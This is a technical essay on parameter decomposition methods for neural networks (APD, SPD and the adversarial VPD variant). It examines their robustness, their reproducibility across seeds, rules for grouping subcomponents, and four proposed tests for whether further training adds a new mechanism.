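The length ratios are the more useful improvement for comparing a network before and after training. APD's simplicity loss penalises the singular values of the components, which shrinks them and forces other components to compensate. SPD penalises only the importances. These may shrink too, but an importance of 0.95 only allows a mask of 0.95, and the subcomponent keeps its full length. With an error of 1% to 3%, a modest strengthening of a real mechanism could be detectable, at least in networks this simple.

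On the compressed-computation network, SPD split the neurons' input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each function, with less mixing between functions than APD. It split the output matrix into 50 subcomponents that were important together on nearly every input, which amounts to a single component of rank 50. APD had found about 100 separate components in that matrix. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes APD's answer to a badly chosen $k$ and describes SPD's as more accurate. That may be right, but SPD's developers didn't know beforehand which answer to expect, so this matrix can't test SPD the way the identity matrix does.

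The penalty's strength also matters here. When $\beta_3$ was too low, several subcomponents responded to the same function. When it was too high, the output matrix split into roughly one piece per function, much like APD's result. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced most of this spurious splitting to SPD allowing masks to fall slightly below zero, which kept gradients flowing. The splitting largely disappeared once they stopped this.

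SPD also handled a version of the task spread over three layers, with 102 functions and 51 neurons, whereas APD had struggled with networks of more than two layers. The results for the two- and three-layer networks varied with the random seed. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' effects were also slightly too large, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* could not explain why.

### Masks chosen to do damage

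Random masks can miss combinations of removals that cause large errors, a weakness that doesn't show up in toy networks. Suppose a hundred supposedly unused subcomponents feed the same neuron, half of them adding 0.1 and half subtracting 0.1. A typical random draw shifts the neuron's input by about 0.29, because the errors mostly average out. Removing only the fifty negative ones shifts it by 5. The masks allow this combination, but random sampling will almost never produce it.

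Random sampling also misses the case that matters most for a short description, in which all the unused subcomponents are almost entirely removed. The chance that a hundred independent values of $r$ all fall below 0.1 is $10^{-100}$. SPD therefore trains on networks in which the unused subcomponents are, on average, at half strength.

When Bushnaq and colleagues tried to scale SPD up to language models, they ran into failures that had not appeared in the toy networks. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps the random masks and adds a second set chosen to do as much damage as possible. An optimiser finds these masks by adjusting the values of $r$ by gradient ascent to increase the KL divergence between the masked network's output and the original's, clipping the values to between 0 and 1 after every step. VPD then trains the subcomponents and importances to keep this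 divergence low under the damaging masks. Searching from scratch on every batch of text would be slow, so during training VPD starts from the previous batch's damaging masks and takes three steps to improve them.

To test whether the adversarial loss helps, the researchers trained a second decomposition without it and kept all other settings the same. The second decomposition was much worse when $r$ was small, a region that random masks rarely reach. In their announcement of the work, Bushnaq and colleagues add that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying which subcomponents a particular prediction relied on, and that this makes them somewhat doubtful of subnetworks found in other ways.

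VPD also adds a residual component for each weight matrix,

$$\Delta = W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

SPD's subcomponents only approximately sum to the network's weights, so VPD adds a residual that makes the sum exact. But a residual of unlimited rank could contain real computation that would go unexplained. VPD therefore penalises the residual's size and fixes its importance at zero, so that the random and adversarial masks can remove any amount of it. In the 67-million-weight transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, removing the residuals entirely raised prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.72.

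VPD also uses a larger predictor of importances. SPD uses tiny networks that each take one number as input, while VPD uses a single transformer that receives the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices, at every position in the text. Its input at each position includes later positions as well as earlier ones, which is useful because a computation on one word may matter only if a later word uses it. The transformer's published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as in the model under study. A predictor of that size could easily recognise individual passages and assign importances for a lookup table. The ablation test guards against this, since a strong enough test rejects such a table however capable the predictor is.

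### Why low rank does not guarantee simplicity

Several mechanisms can add up to a rank-one matrix, and then neither the rank nor the importance penalty gives any reason to separate them.

*Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a network that demonstrates this. It divides each layer into blocks of neurons and passes data back and forth between a pair of blocks, while a large negative bias switches off all the others. Each pair has its own weights, so it can hold its own circuit. Exactly one circuit runs at a time, and the construction has no interference error. In the version that Bushnaq and colleagues discuss, 64 rank-one circuits fit into layers 21 neurons wide, and groups of eight circuits share the same origin or target.

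Take the eight circuits that start from the same neuron. They all have the same read direction $v$, so their sum is

$$u_1 v^\top + \dots + u_8 v^\top = (u_1 + \dots + u_8)\, v^\top,$$

which again has rank one. On any input that uses one of these circuits, the merged subcomponent writes to all eight targets, and the bias suppresses seven of them. The output is correct. With either 64 separate subcomponents or eight merged ones, each input needs exactly one, so the importance penalty is the same. The merged version nonetheless contains eight times as many mechanisms per piece.

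VPD breaks the tie with a penalty on how often a subcomponent is important. If every importance is 0 or 1, and $n_c$ is the number of positions, out of $N$ in a batch, at which subcomponent $c$ is important, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c n_c \log_2 (1 + n_c).$$

A VPD training batch has $N = 32{,}768$ positions. If the 64 circuits are equally common, each separate subcomponent is important at 512 positions and the penalty is about 9. Each of the eight merged subcomponents is important at 4,096 positions and the penalty is about 12, so separating them now gives the lower penalty.

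Bushnaq and colleagues derive the logarithm from description length. Rounding a subcomponent's weights to $b$ bits causes an error proportional to $2^{-b}$ wherever the network uses it. More frequent use increases the total error, so the number of bits needed to keep that error constant grows with the logarithm of the frequency. They admit that they settled on the formula largely by trial and error. The problem it addresses did occur in their decompositions, where some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the dot product with the read direction was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

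With these additions, the complete VPD loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VPD}} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \|\Delta\|^2.$$

The first two terms train for mechanistic faithfulness, the third for minimality, and the fourth for simplicity, while the last keeps the residuals small. The two ablation losses have equal weight. Of the other weights, the one on importance usually needs the most careful tuning. The decomposition collapses if it is too high, and too many subcomponents are in use at once if it is too low. A low weight on frequency tends to give fewer subcomponents, each with several roles. The number of pieces in a network therefore depends partly on these settings, much as it depended on $\alpha$ in the description-length formula behind APD.

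In the discussion of their announcement, Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the method would have trouble telling apart circuits in the same layer that are all in use at every position, or circuits that are always in use together. It would therefore have trouble separating an old mechanism from one that training adds alongside it, if the new one always runs with the old.

### How much robustness is enough?

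The obvious objection to VPD is that its decomposition fails its own test once the attack is strong enough. Bushnaq and colleagues attacked the finished decomposition with new masks, giving the optimiser more and more steps:

| Attack steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

With random masks the divergence is about 0.24. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277$, or about 10.8. After 160 attack steps, the masked model's divergence is far higher than that, so it must be giving almost no probability to tokens to which the original model gives high probability. The attack can ablate each subcomponent only to the extent that VPD scores it as unimportant.

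Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be too strict a demand. In a network with superposition, circuits that are not in use still contribute a little noise, and the network works because the noise mostly cancels. An unlimited attack can remove the circuits whose noise is negative and keep those whose noise is positive, so even a good decomposition of such a network would fail. In the example above with a hundred small subcomponents, this kind of attack turns a harmless shift of 0.29 into a shift of 5. With ten thousand subcomponents, the ratio between the worst case and a typical random draw would grow from 17 to 173.

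They therefore limit the attack by requiring each subcomponent to have the same value of $r$ on every sequence in the batch when they test a decomposition. This prevents the attack from tuning its masks to the noise in a single passage. Their example is an editor who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology and removes the subcomponents that matter only in biological texts. The edited model should behave as before on other subjects, and the editor's choice is very unlikely to line up with the noise on an unrelated sentence. They suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations that people will actually perform, and they call a decomposition that meets this standard "mostly mechanistically faithful".

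Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives independent evidence for the noise. It rewrites a trained one-layer transformer as a set of direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The token "IN" has a strong connection to the continuation "utions", which never follows it in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01. The effects vary continuously, with no gap between connections that matter and connections that don't, which supports the view that a line between used and unused parts is partly a matter of choice. However, these connections are different objects from VPD's subcomponents, and removing the connections with the least effect is the opposite of a worst-case attack.

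The reply is right in principle, and a divergence of zero would be the wrong target, but it doesn't explain the figures in the table, which already come from the limited attack. The test batch had 128 sequences of 512 tokens, or 65,536 positions, and only about 10,000 subcomponents were alive. An attack with so few settings to choose cannot fit the noise at each position separately. It found one pattern of removals that ruins the model's predictions across the batch, which is the kind of systematic defect the limit was designed to expose.

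Some of the damage may not indicate a fault in the decomposition. A shared mask could exploit noise that has a similar effect on most texts. The attack can also remove half of a mechanism that consists of two subcomponents, which is stricter than the definition requires, since the definition concerns whole components. The figures don't distinguish these causes from subcomponents that mix mechanisms, or from a predictor that rates a needed subcomponent as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they suspect that much higher robustness is achievable.

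Their practical standard also suits editing a model better than comparing it before and after training. An editor picks a few subcomponents for reasons unrelated to the noise. Training, like the attack, is an optimisation process, and it may run for thousands of steps. If 320 steps are enough to find a harmful way of weakening subcomponents that VPD lists as unimportant, a training run could find a useful one. The new behaviour would then come from subcomponents listed as unimportant on those inputs, and anyone relying on the list would look for its source in the wrong place. To rule this out, researchers would have to scale the old subcomponents, including the supposedly unimportant ones, by the amounts that training changed them and check whether the new behaviour appears.

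## Whether a network has one correct set of components

Calling a component new requires a list of the old ones to compare it with. That list should have a definite length, and running the same method again on the same weights should produce the same entries. With VPD, the number of subcomponents is fairly stable, but the subcomponents themselves change a good deal from run to run. The number of mechanisms built from them depends on a setting that VPD's developers did not tune carefully.

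### From subcomponents to mechanisms

Turning VPD's subcomponents into larger mechanisms takes a separate grouping step. Bushnaq and colleagues base it on the same description-length principle that Braun and colleagues used to define components. Sorting the subcomponents into $k$ groups costs

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \big( \log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i \big),$$

where $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in group $i$, and $s_i$ is the number of text positions at which the group is important. A group counts as important wherever at least one member has an importance above 0.01. The two terms in brackets are again the bits for naming a group and for describing its pieces.

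The algorithm starts with one subcomponent per group and merges two groups at a time. To avoid getting stuck, it picks each merge at random from roughly the five that give the lowest value of the objective. It continues until one group remains, then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the objective.

Suppose two subcomponents are equally common, each important at $s$ positions, and $q$ is the probability that one is important where the other is. At least one of them is then important at $(2-q)s$ positions. Kept apart, they cost $2s(\log_2 k + \alpha)$. Merged, they cost $(2-q)s(\log_2 k + 2\alpha)$, if we ignore the difference between $k$ and $k-1$. Merging is cheaper when

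$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

With 10,000 groups, $\log_2 k$ is about 13.3. Two parts that co-occur 50% of the time merge if $\alpha$ is below 6.6, and two parts that co-occur 90% of the time merge if it is below 59.8. If each part is important at 1,000 positions, the costs in bits are:

| $\alpha$ | Kept apart | Merged, 50% co-occurrence | Merged, 90% co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
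| 5 | 36,575 | 34,932 | 25,616 |
| 10 | 46,575 | 49,932 | 36,616 |
| 60 | 146,575 | 199,932 | 146,616 |

The weights are the same in every row. Each pair counts as one mechanism at $\alpha = 5$, only the second pair does at $\alpha = 10$, and neither does at $\alpha = 60$.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that they did not sweep $\alpha$ very carefully and that their groups may not be the best ones. This hardly affected their analyses, which rarely used the groups because most subcomponents were interpretable individually, but it matters much more for counting mechanisms.

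The cost formula can even favour merging two rare subcomponents that are never important at the same position. Every merge reduces $k$ by one, so naming each of the other groups takes slightly fewer bits. In the 67-million-weight transformer, about 205 of 10,000 subcomponents are important at an average position, so one merge saves $205 \times \log_2(10{,}000/9{,}999)$, or about 0.03 bits per position. If two such subcomponents are each important at 0.2% of positions, merging them adds only $0.004\alpha$ bits per position, so the formula favours the merge for any $\alpha$ below about 7.

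Very common subcomponents have the opposite problem. If two unrelated subcomponents are each important at 97% of positions, then wherever one is important, the other will be too 97% of the time by chance, and they merge at any $\alpha$ below about 215. In the transformer, one query and one key subcomponent in the same attention layer are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. These two work together to direct attention to recent tokens, so grouping them is reasonable, but the formula would also group an unrelated pair that was equally common. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* instead uses the correlation between importance scores, which is zero for unrelated subcomponents however common they are. This method recovered the known mechanisms of synthetic networks.

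VPD's grouping also compares importances only at the same position in the text. The query and key parts of an attention mechanism may matter at different positions, and then this comparison gives no basis for grouping them.

### Comparing the grouping rules

In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ten measures of whether two subcomponents belong together. The main test used 20 published decompositions of toy networks, 15 from SPD and 5 from VPD, with mechanism labels derived from the networks' weights. The score was the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one.

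Grouping subcomponents by co-occurrence, or how often they are important together, scored 0.99. Mayner had predicted that Fisher cosine, which uses gradients to compare the subcomponents' effects on the output, would score highest, but it scored −0.01. When importances were rounded to 0 or 1, the co-occurrence score depended on the threshold. It was 0.98 at a threshold of 0.1 but 0.76 at 0.01, VPD's default.

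These scores support grouping by co-occurrence. They give little evidence about whether it can find the number of groups, because Mayner supplied the true number in advance. Co-occurrence did no better than chance on a separate set of 27 decompositions with planted mechanisms, where Fisher cosine scored 0.36.

Nobody knows the true number of groups for the 67-million-weight transformer. Mayner tried six values from 128 to 4,096 and chose the one at which running the model on a subset of its groups damaged its predictions least. The damage score was lowest at 1,024 groups (0.0080), but only slightly higher at 512 (0.0094) and 2,048 (0.0107). The count of 1,024 mechanisms is therefore only the best of the six values tried.

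At that setting, the co-occurrence groups captured some behaviour well. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the selected groups alone restored 99.9% of the model's preference for "her", while groups formed by two gradient-based rules restored almost none. A grouping can evidently be useful without determining how many mechanisms the network has.

### One component or a hundred

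The number of components can also depend on the method. For the output matrix of the compressed-computation network, APD gave about 100 components, while SPD gave a single component of rank 50.

APD's answer would be preferable on description length alone. When one function is active, naming and describing one of a hundred rank-one components takes $\log_2 k + \alpha$ bits, while a component of rank 50 takes $\log_2 k + 50\alpha$.

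The hundred components also have to sum to the matrix, which limits how much of the needed output they can supply. In the earlier example of three features sharing a plane, each feature's component could supply only two-thirds of the output it needed, which is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. Here the output matrix has rank 50 and serves 100 functions. If each function uses a fixed pattern of neurons, a hundred rank-one components that sum to the matrix can supply, on average, only half of the output their functions need.

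In the runs in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, when too high a penalty on importance split the matrix in this way, the importances fell far below 1 and the masked network reproduced the original output poorly.

SPD's answer is better supported than APD's. But Braun and colleagues had only the APD result, and they took its hundred components to be real. If their choice of $k$ caused the discrepancy, that one setting changed the count by a factor of a hundred.

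### A steady number of subcomponents

The number of subcomponents is more stable than the number of mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same transformer with room for half, one, two and four times the original 38,912 subcomponents. Each run ended with 6,500 to 7,000 alive, meaning important at least once per million tokens. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the room they were given. They report the same pattern for decomposition in every other model they have tried, including toy networks and a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

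This is good evidence that VPD doesn't keep splitting the network into finer pieces when it has room for them. The exact number of alive subcomponents still depends on what counts as alive. The decomposition at the original capacity has about 10,000 under a different criterion, an average importance above one in a million.

A stable number of components also doesn't guarantee that the components are the same, since a matrix can be split into the same number of components in many ways.

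Bushnaq and colleagues looked for splitting directly by comparing the subcomponents in their smallest and largest runs. They counted two subcomponents as a match if the cosine similarity of their write directions was above 0.5. Only 2.7% of the smaller run's subcomponents had more than one match in the larger run, compared with 57% of features in the corresponding test of per-layer transcoders. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit, and the next experiment shows that poor matches are common.

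### Different seeds, different pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD five times on the same weights with different random seeds to see whether it finds the same subcomponents each time. For each subcomponent in one run, they found the subcomponent in another run with the highest cosine similarity to it, then averaged these similarities. They did the same for transcoders and for untrained VPD subcomponents.

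| Compared across seeds | Mean best-match cosine | Untrained baseline |
|---|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 | |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on local reconstruction | 0.81 | |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on local reconstruction | 0.61 | |
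| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 | |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 | |

The figure for whole subcomponents is lower because the cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. If the read directions have a similarity of 0.5 and so do the write directions, the whole subcomponents have a similarity of 0.25.

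A similarity of 0.28 is far above chance but much too low to treat the subcomponents as a reproducible list of the network's parts. The average could mean that a quarter of the subcomponents recur almost exactly and the rest don't recur at all, or that all of them recur only approximately. The first case would be much better, since the reproducible quarter could serve as a reliable partial list.

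The transcoder results suggest that the training target is partly responsible. Per-layer transcoders agree well across seeds when they learn to reproduce each layer's own output, but their agreement falls from 0.81 to 0.44 when they learn from the model's final output, as VPD does. Many internal changes don't affect the final output, so that target constrains the pieces less. Bushnaq and colleagues are wary of using each layer's output as the target because a perfect copy of the activations would include superposition noise that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

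Cao and colleagues agree that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone don't determine which one to choose. To narrow the choice, they tie each weight component to a feature of the activations and require the components to reproduce the matrix's own output. This may well make the results more stable, but their main experiments test whether the components are interpretable, distinct and useful for editing, rather than whether they are stable. Their method also leaves out VPD's requirement that unused components can be ablated in any combination. Activation features themselves vary between seeds, so tying components to them could add a second source of disagreement.

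### Why two runs can disagree

Some disagreement between runs is harmless. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) list several causes, including mechanisms of rank two or more. VPD has to represent such a mechanism as several rank-one pieces, and only their sum is meaningful. In the earlier example of two ways to split the identity matrix, the best-match cosine between the pieces is 0.5, although both sets of pieces sum to the identity.

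Whether the split is arbitrary depends on how often the network uses the pieces separately. If it uses two pieces on different inputs, replacing them with mixtures makes both mixtures important on all of those inputs, which raises the importance penalty. Mixing pieces that it always uses together doesn't raise the penalty. This fits the toy results, where SPD recovered the columns of the superposition model almost perfectly across seeds. Each column has its own input feature, so the network often uses it without the others.

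If this were the main reason for the low scores, comparing whole groups should raise agreement sharply, but agreement rose only from 0.28 to 0.32. Either other causes matter more or the groups are wrong, and it's hard to say which because $\alpha$ wasn't tuned.

Another cause is what Vigouroux and Sharkey call system drift. An attention layer compares queries and keys through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. If a rotation $R$ turns both sets of vectors, the product doesn't change:

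$$(R W_Q)^\top (R W_K) = W_Q^\top R^\top R\, W_K = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

A decomposition can therefore drift away from the write directions the network uses in these two matrices without changing the network's behaviour. Adversarial ablation should discourage this because it mixes original and reconstructed weights, and a rotated query does not match an unrotated key. But Vigouroux and Sharkey consistently find that these write directions are less reproducible than the others, which suggests some drift remains. Runs may also differ because training stopped before they converged.

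Redundancy is more troublesome, because minimality favors keeping only one of two mechanisms that do the same job. The resulting list of components can therefore omit a mechanism that the network already has. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small transformer to copy a number, randomly switching off one of its two attention layers during training so that each layer learned to do the job alone. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents. They also found preliminary signs that decomposition misses redundant mechanisms in how a language model handles CSS, the code that styles web pages.

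### Better agreement on a smaller problem

The best evidence for reproducibility in a language model comes from targeted decomposition, which splits only the weights used on chosen inputs and puts everything else in a catch-all component. Vigouroux and Sharkey applied it to the same 67-million-weight transformer with two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The components from two runs with different seeds matched closely, especially in their read directions.

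They then decomposed the model for each prompt separately and compared the results with the joint decomposition. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate ones. Of these, 18 matched only in the numpy decomposition, 19 matched only in the pandas decomposition, and 32 matched in both, so the model apparently uses them for both prompts. A method that returned arbitrary pieces would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

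But the agreement is about a much coarser description than the full decomposition of the same model, which uses 1,708 subcomponents on these two prompts, 22 times as many. With so few inputs, separate mechanisms can respond in fixed proportion to each other on all the target data, and targeted decomposition may add them together into one piece. It can also capture only part of a mechanism, so the number of subcomponents depends on the data as well as the weights. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the toy network with the identity matrix in the middle, targeting one input feature gave one subcomponent for that matrix, while targeting three gave the full two.

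### Is there a right answer to find?

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network must have a single correct decomposition. Neural networks are highly degenerate, meaning that many different settings of their weights work about equally well. They think there may likewise be many optimal sets of components, all mechanistically faithful.

Similar problems arise in other interpretability research. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour with zero error, several valid interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the network's computations perfectly under causal tests. These explanations were not parameter components, and the tests did not require the parts to sum to the weights, but the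 results show that more than one explanation can pass a demanding test.

The result can also depend on the choice of test. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines groups of neurons in pre-trained language models from three families. Setting these neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with values from other inputs. Parameter decomposition avoids this particular choice because it ablates weights, for which zero is a natural baseline.

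Mathematical work on identifiability mostly addresses a different problem. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026), for example, concerns when the function a network computes determines its weights, whereas parameter decomposition starts with known weights and splits them into components. One distinction from the identifiability work still applies, which is that proving a solution unique among those meeting some extra conditions is weaker than proving it unique among all solutions. A uniqueness theorem for components would have to state whether it covered every faithful decomposition or only those with, say, a particular penalty on frequency.

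The idea that a network can have many equally good decompositions is still a conjecture. VPD's published decomposition fails under strong adversarial attack, so the different runs may have produced flawed approximations of a single good decomposition instead of several good ones. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that the field lacks a principled measure of how simple a subcomponent is. Decompositions that score equally well under the present penalties might score differently under a better one.

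How much this matters depends on what the decomposition is for. Bushnaq and colleagues consider agreement across seeds desirable but think mechanistic faithfulness is probably closer to what a method should achieve. That is reasonable if the goal is to explain a prediction or edit a model, because a faithful decomposition can support both even if another run would have divided the weights differently.

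The choice of decomposition matters more when deciding whether a component is new, because the answer depends on which components were there before. If two faithful decompositions of the old weights contain different components, a component could be new relative to one and old relative to the other. A claim that a component is new would have to hold across all the good decompositions, or concern something they share, such as the summed weights of a whole mechanism.

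## What would make a component new: four tests

Suppose researchers decompose a network, train it further and decompose it again. They could use at least four tests to determine whether the further training added a component. Each test compares a weight matrix $W$ from before that training with the same matrix afterward, $W'$. The update is $\Delta W = W' - W$, and the alive subcomponents of $W$ are $u_c v_c^\top$.

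- Difference test: the weights changed, so $\Delta W \neq 0$.
- Span test: no rescaling of the old subcomponents produces the update. In symbols, $\Delta W \neq \sum_c a_c u_c v_c^\top$ for every choice of the numbers $a_c$.
- Matching test: the decomposition of $W'$ contains a subcomponent whose cosine similarity to every subcomponent of $W$ is below some threshold.
- Reproduction test: the old subcomponents can't reproduce the trained network's behaviour, however one rescales and rewires them, but they can with the help of an added one.

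Only parts of these tests come from published work. Bushnaq and colleagues propose something close to the span test as future work, and the matching test uses a rule from their search for split subcomponents. The reproduction test is a reconstruction that combines their subcomponents with a form of update that Lingam, Tejaswi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *SVFT* for parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

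### Three edits to a pentagon

SPD recovers the mechanisms of the toy model of superposition almost perfectly, so this model shows how the tests behave when the decomposition itself causes little error. In the version with five features in two dimensions, let the five columns of the weight matrix have length 1 and point at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, forming a regular pentagon. Each feature's subcomponent reads that feature's input and writes along the matching column. A second matrix reads the features back out, with a bias of −0.31 to cancel the overlap between neighboring columns.

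Here are three edits to the first matrix:

- Doubling column 1 is a rescaling. Feature 1 comes out stronger, with some false signals on its neighbours.
- Replacing column 1 with a copy of column 3 is a rewiring. The new column is 144 degrees from the old one, a cosine of −0.81. The network now reports feature 3 whenever feature 1 is in its input.
- Adding a sixth feature requires a new column. Six evenly spaced columns are 60 degrees apart, so the pentagon has to open into a hexagon.

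The third edit has a published basis. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied this network with six inputs and two dimensions, and proved that the pentagon and the hexagon are both critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. In the pentagon, small changes to the two entries of the sixth column and to its bias don't affect the loss. In the hexagon, all three numbers matter, and the loss is lower (0.048 instead of 0.069). They also saw long plateaus and sudden drops in the loss during training, as networks moved from simpler arrangements to more complex ones with lower loss.

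The five old columns can't all stay in place when the pentagon becomes a hexagon. If column 1 stays, the other four turn by 12, 24, 24 and 12 degrees, and the sixth column appears at 180 degrees. No rotation of the hexagon brings the largest turn below 24 degrees. In the networks of Chen and colleagues, the columns also grow, from a length of about 1.17 in the pentagon to about 1.32 in the hexagon, according to their formulas. The hand-built version keeps all lengths at 1.

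The update therefore differs from the new component. Even with equal lengths, the new column makes up only 70% of the update's squared size, and its cosine similarity with the update is 0.84. Bushnaq and colleagues mention that one could apply VPD to the weight difference alone. In this example, a perfect decomposition of the difference by input feature would list five pieces, four of which only make room for the sixth feature.

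### Changed weights

All three edits pass the difference test, and so does nearly everything developers do to a language model. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares released base models with their further-trained versions. Only 2 of the 339 weight arrays in Qwen2.5-7B stayed identical, both small bias vectors, and none of the 291 in Llama-3.1-8B did. Yet the changes were small, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the old and new versions of a transformer block in all eight model pairs.

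Requiring a minimum update size wouldn't help. In the pentagon, the doubling gives an update of length 1, the sixth feature 1.20 and the rewiring 1.90, so any threshold that lets the sixth feature through also lets the rewiring through. In released models, the update size depends heavily on how developers trained them. The average change was 0.6% of the size of the weights in Mistral v0.3 and between 11% and 16% in the Llama 3.2 models. The paper links this difference to heavier use of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

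### Updates outside the old span

Subcomponents are directions in parameter space, so one can project an update onto them, as Bushnaq and colleagues suggest doing for single training steps. The projection gives each old subcomponent a coefficient that shows how much the step strengthened or weakened it. The remainder is the part of the update outside the span of the old subcomponents.

But the old subcomponents cover very little of the space. In layer 1 of the transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the value matrix (which determines what information attention carries) has $768 \times 768 = 589{,}824$ weights. VPD found 226 alive subcomponents in it. They span at most 226 dimensions, or 0.04% of the space, so an update has to satisfy at least 589,598 linear conditions to count as pure rescaling. Even all 1,024 subcomponents available to VPD for this matrix would span at most 0.17%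 of the space.

Nothing in gradient descent makes its updates satisfy those conditions. At one text position, the gradient for a matrix is the outer product of the error signal at its output and the full activation vector at its input, which includes a lot that no old subcomponent of the matrix reads. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by the same factor, is a rare update that stays inside the span, but only if the old set includes the residual component and the subcomponents that are not alive.

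An obvious repair is to measure how much of the update lies outside the span. For the sixth feature, 99% of the squared update does. For the rewiring, the figure is only 10%, because most of that change runs backwards along feature 1's old column. This looks promising until one turns a single old column by 12 degrees and changes nothing else, which also gives 99%. A column of fixed length that turns by an angle $\theta$ has a share of

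$$\frac{1 + \cos\theta}{2}$$

of its squared change outside the span, so the smallest turns look the most novel. Real training surely turns thousands of subcomponents slightly, and this measure would count nearly all of that as new.

### No match in the old list

The matching test compares two lists of subcomponents, so it depends on the rule for a match. Bushnaq and colleagues compared only write directions, and thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 gave them much the same results as 0.5. Here is the best match for the changed subcomponent in each pentagon edit, under that rule and two others:

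| What the rule compares | Doubled column | Rewired column | Sixth feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write directions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Read directions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Whole subcomponents | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Comparing write directions alone misses both the rewiring and the sixth feature, whose column lies only 36 degrees from two old ones. Comparing whole subcomponents detects both but doesn't distinguish them. All three figures together distinguish them, because the rewired subcomponent's read and write directions each have a perfect match, but the whole subcomponent has none. No old subcomponent both reads input 1 and writes along column 3.

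The sign of a write direction has no meaning by itself, because negating both $u$ and $v$ leaves $uv^\top$ unchanged, but the sign of a whole subcomponent does. A rule that ignored signs would count the rewired column and the column it replaced as a match, although they point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.81.

Even a good rule needs a control, because two decompositions of the same weights can differ. The natural control is to decompose the old model twice, with different random seeds, and count the subcomponents in one run that have no match in the other. Unmatched subcomponents in the new model are evidence that training added something only if there are more of them than in this control. In the toy model the control is easy to pass, because SPD finds the same columns whatever the seed.

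In the 67-million-weight transformer, the mean best match between whole subcomponents from different seeds was only 0.28. With that mean, at most 57% of them can have a match of 0.5 or better, so at least 43% would count as new even with no further training. In a decomposition with 6,500 alive subcomponents, that is about 2,800 false discoveries, and ten subcomponents that training had really added would be lost among them. Using the seed comparison as a control for training is a reconstruction.

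In a second control, also a reconstruction, researchers would train the old model a little further on the kind of data it has already learned, then decompose it again. This would show how many unmatched subcomponents come from ordinary drift. They could also start the second decomposition from the old subcomponents, which should reduce disagreement between runs. But that would bias the method towards finding the old ones again, so they would have to plant a new component and check that the method could still find it.

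False discoveries of this kind have already happened in work on activations. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. If a feature's direction for the base model has length zero, the feature appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that for most such features in a standard crosscoder, either the sparsity penalty had shrunk the base model's direction to zero even though the base model had the feature, or other dictionary entries represented the feature in the base model.

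A different sparsity rule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Barez and colleagues point out that a feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning, and that dictionary methods can't yet distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. They recommend treating exclusive features as hypotheses that need further validation.

The pentagon is an extreme case. Rotating both matrices of the toy model by 72 degrees leaves the outputs unchanged, but it moves every feature to the direction its neighbour had, which looks like five rewirings. The difference, span and matching tests all count this as a change, so a better test has to involve what the network does.

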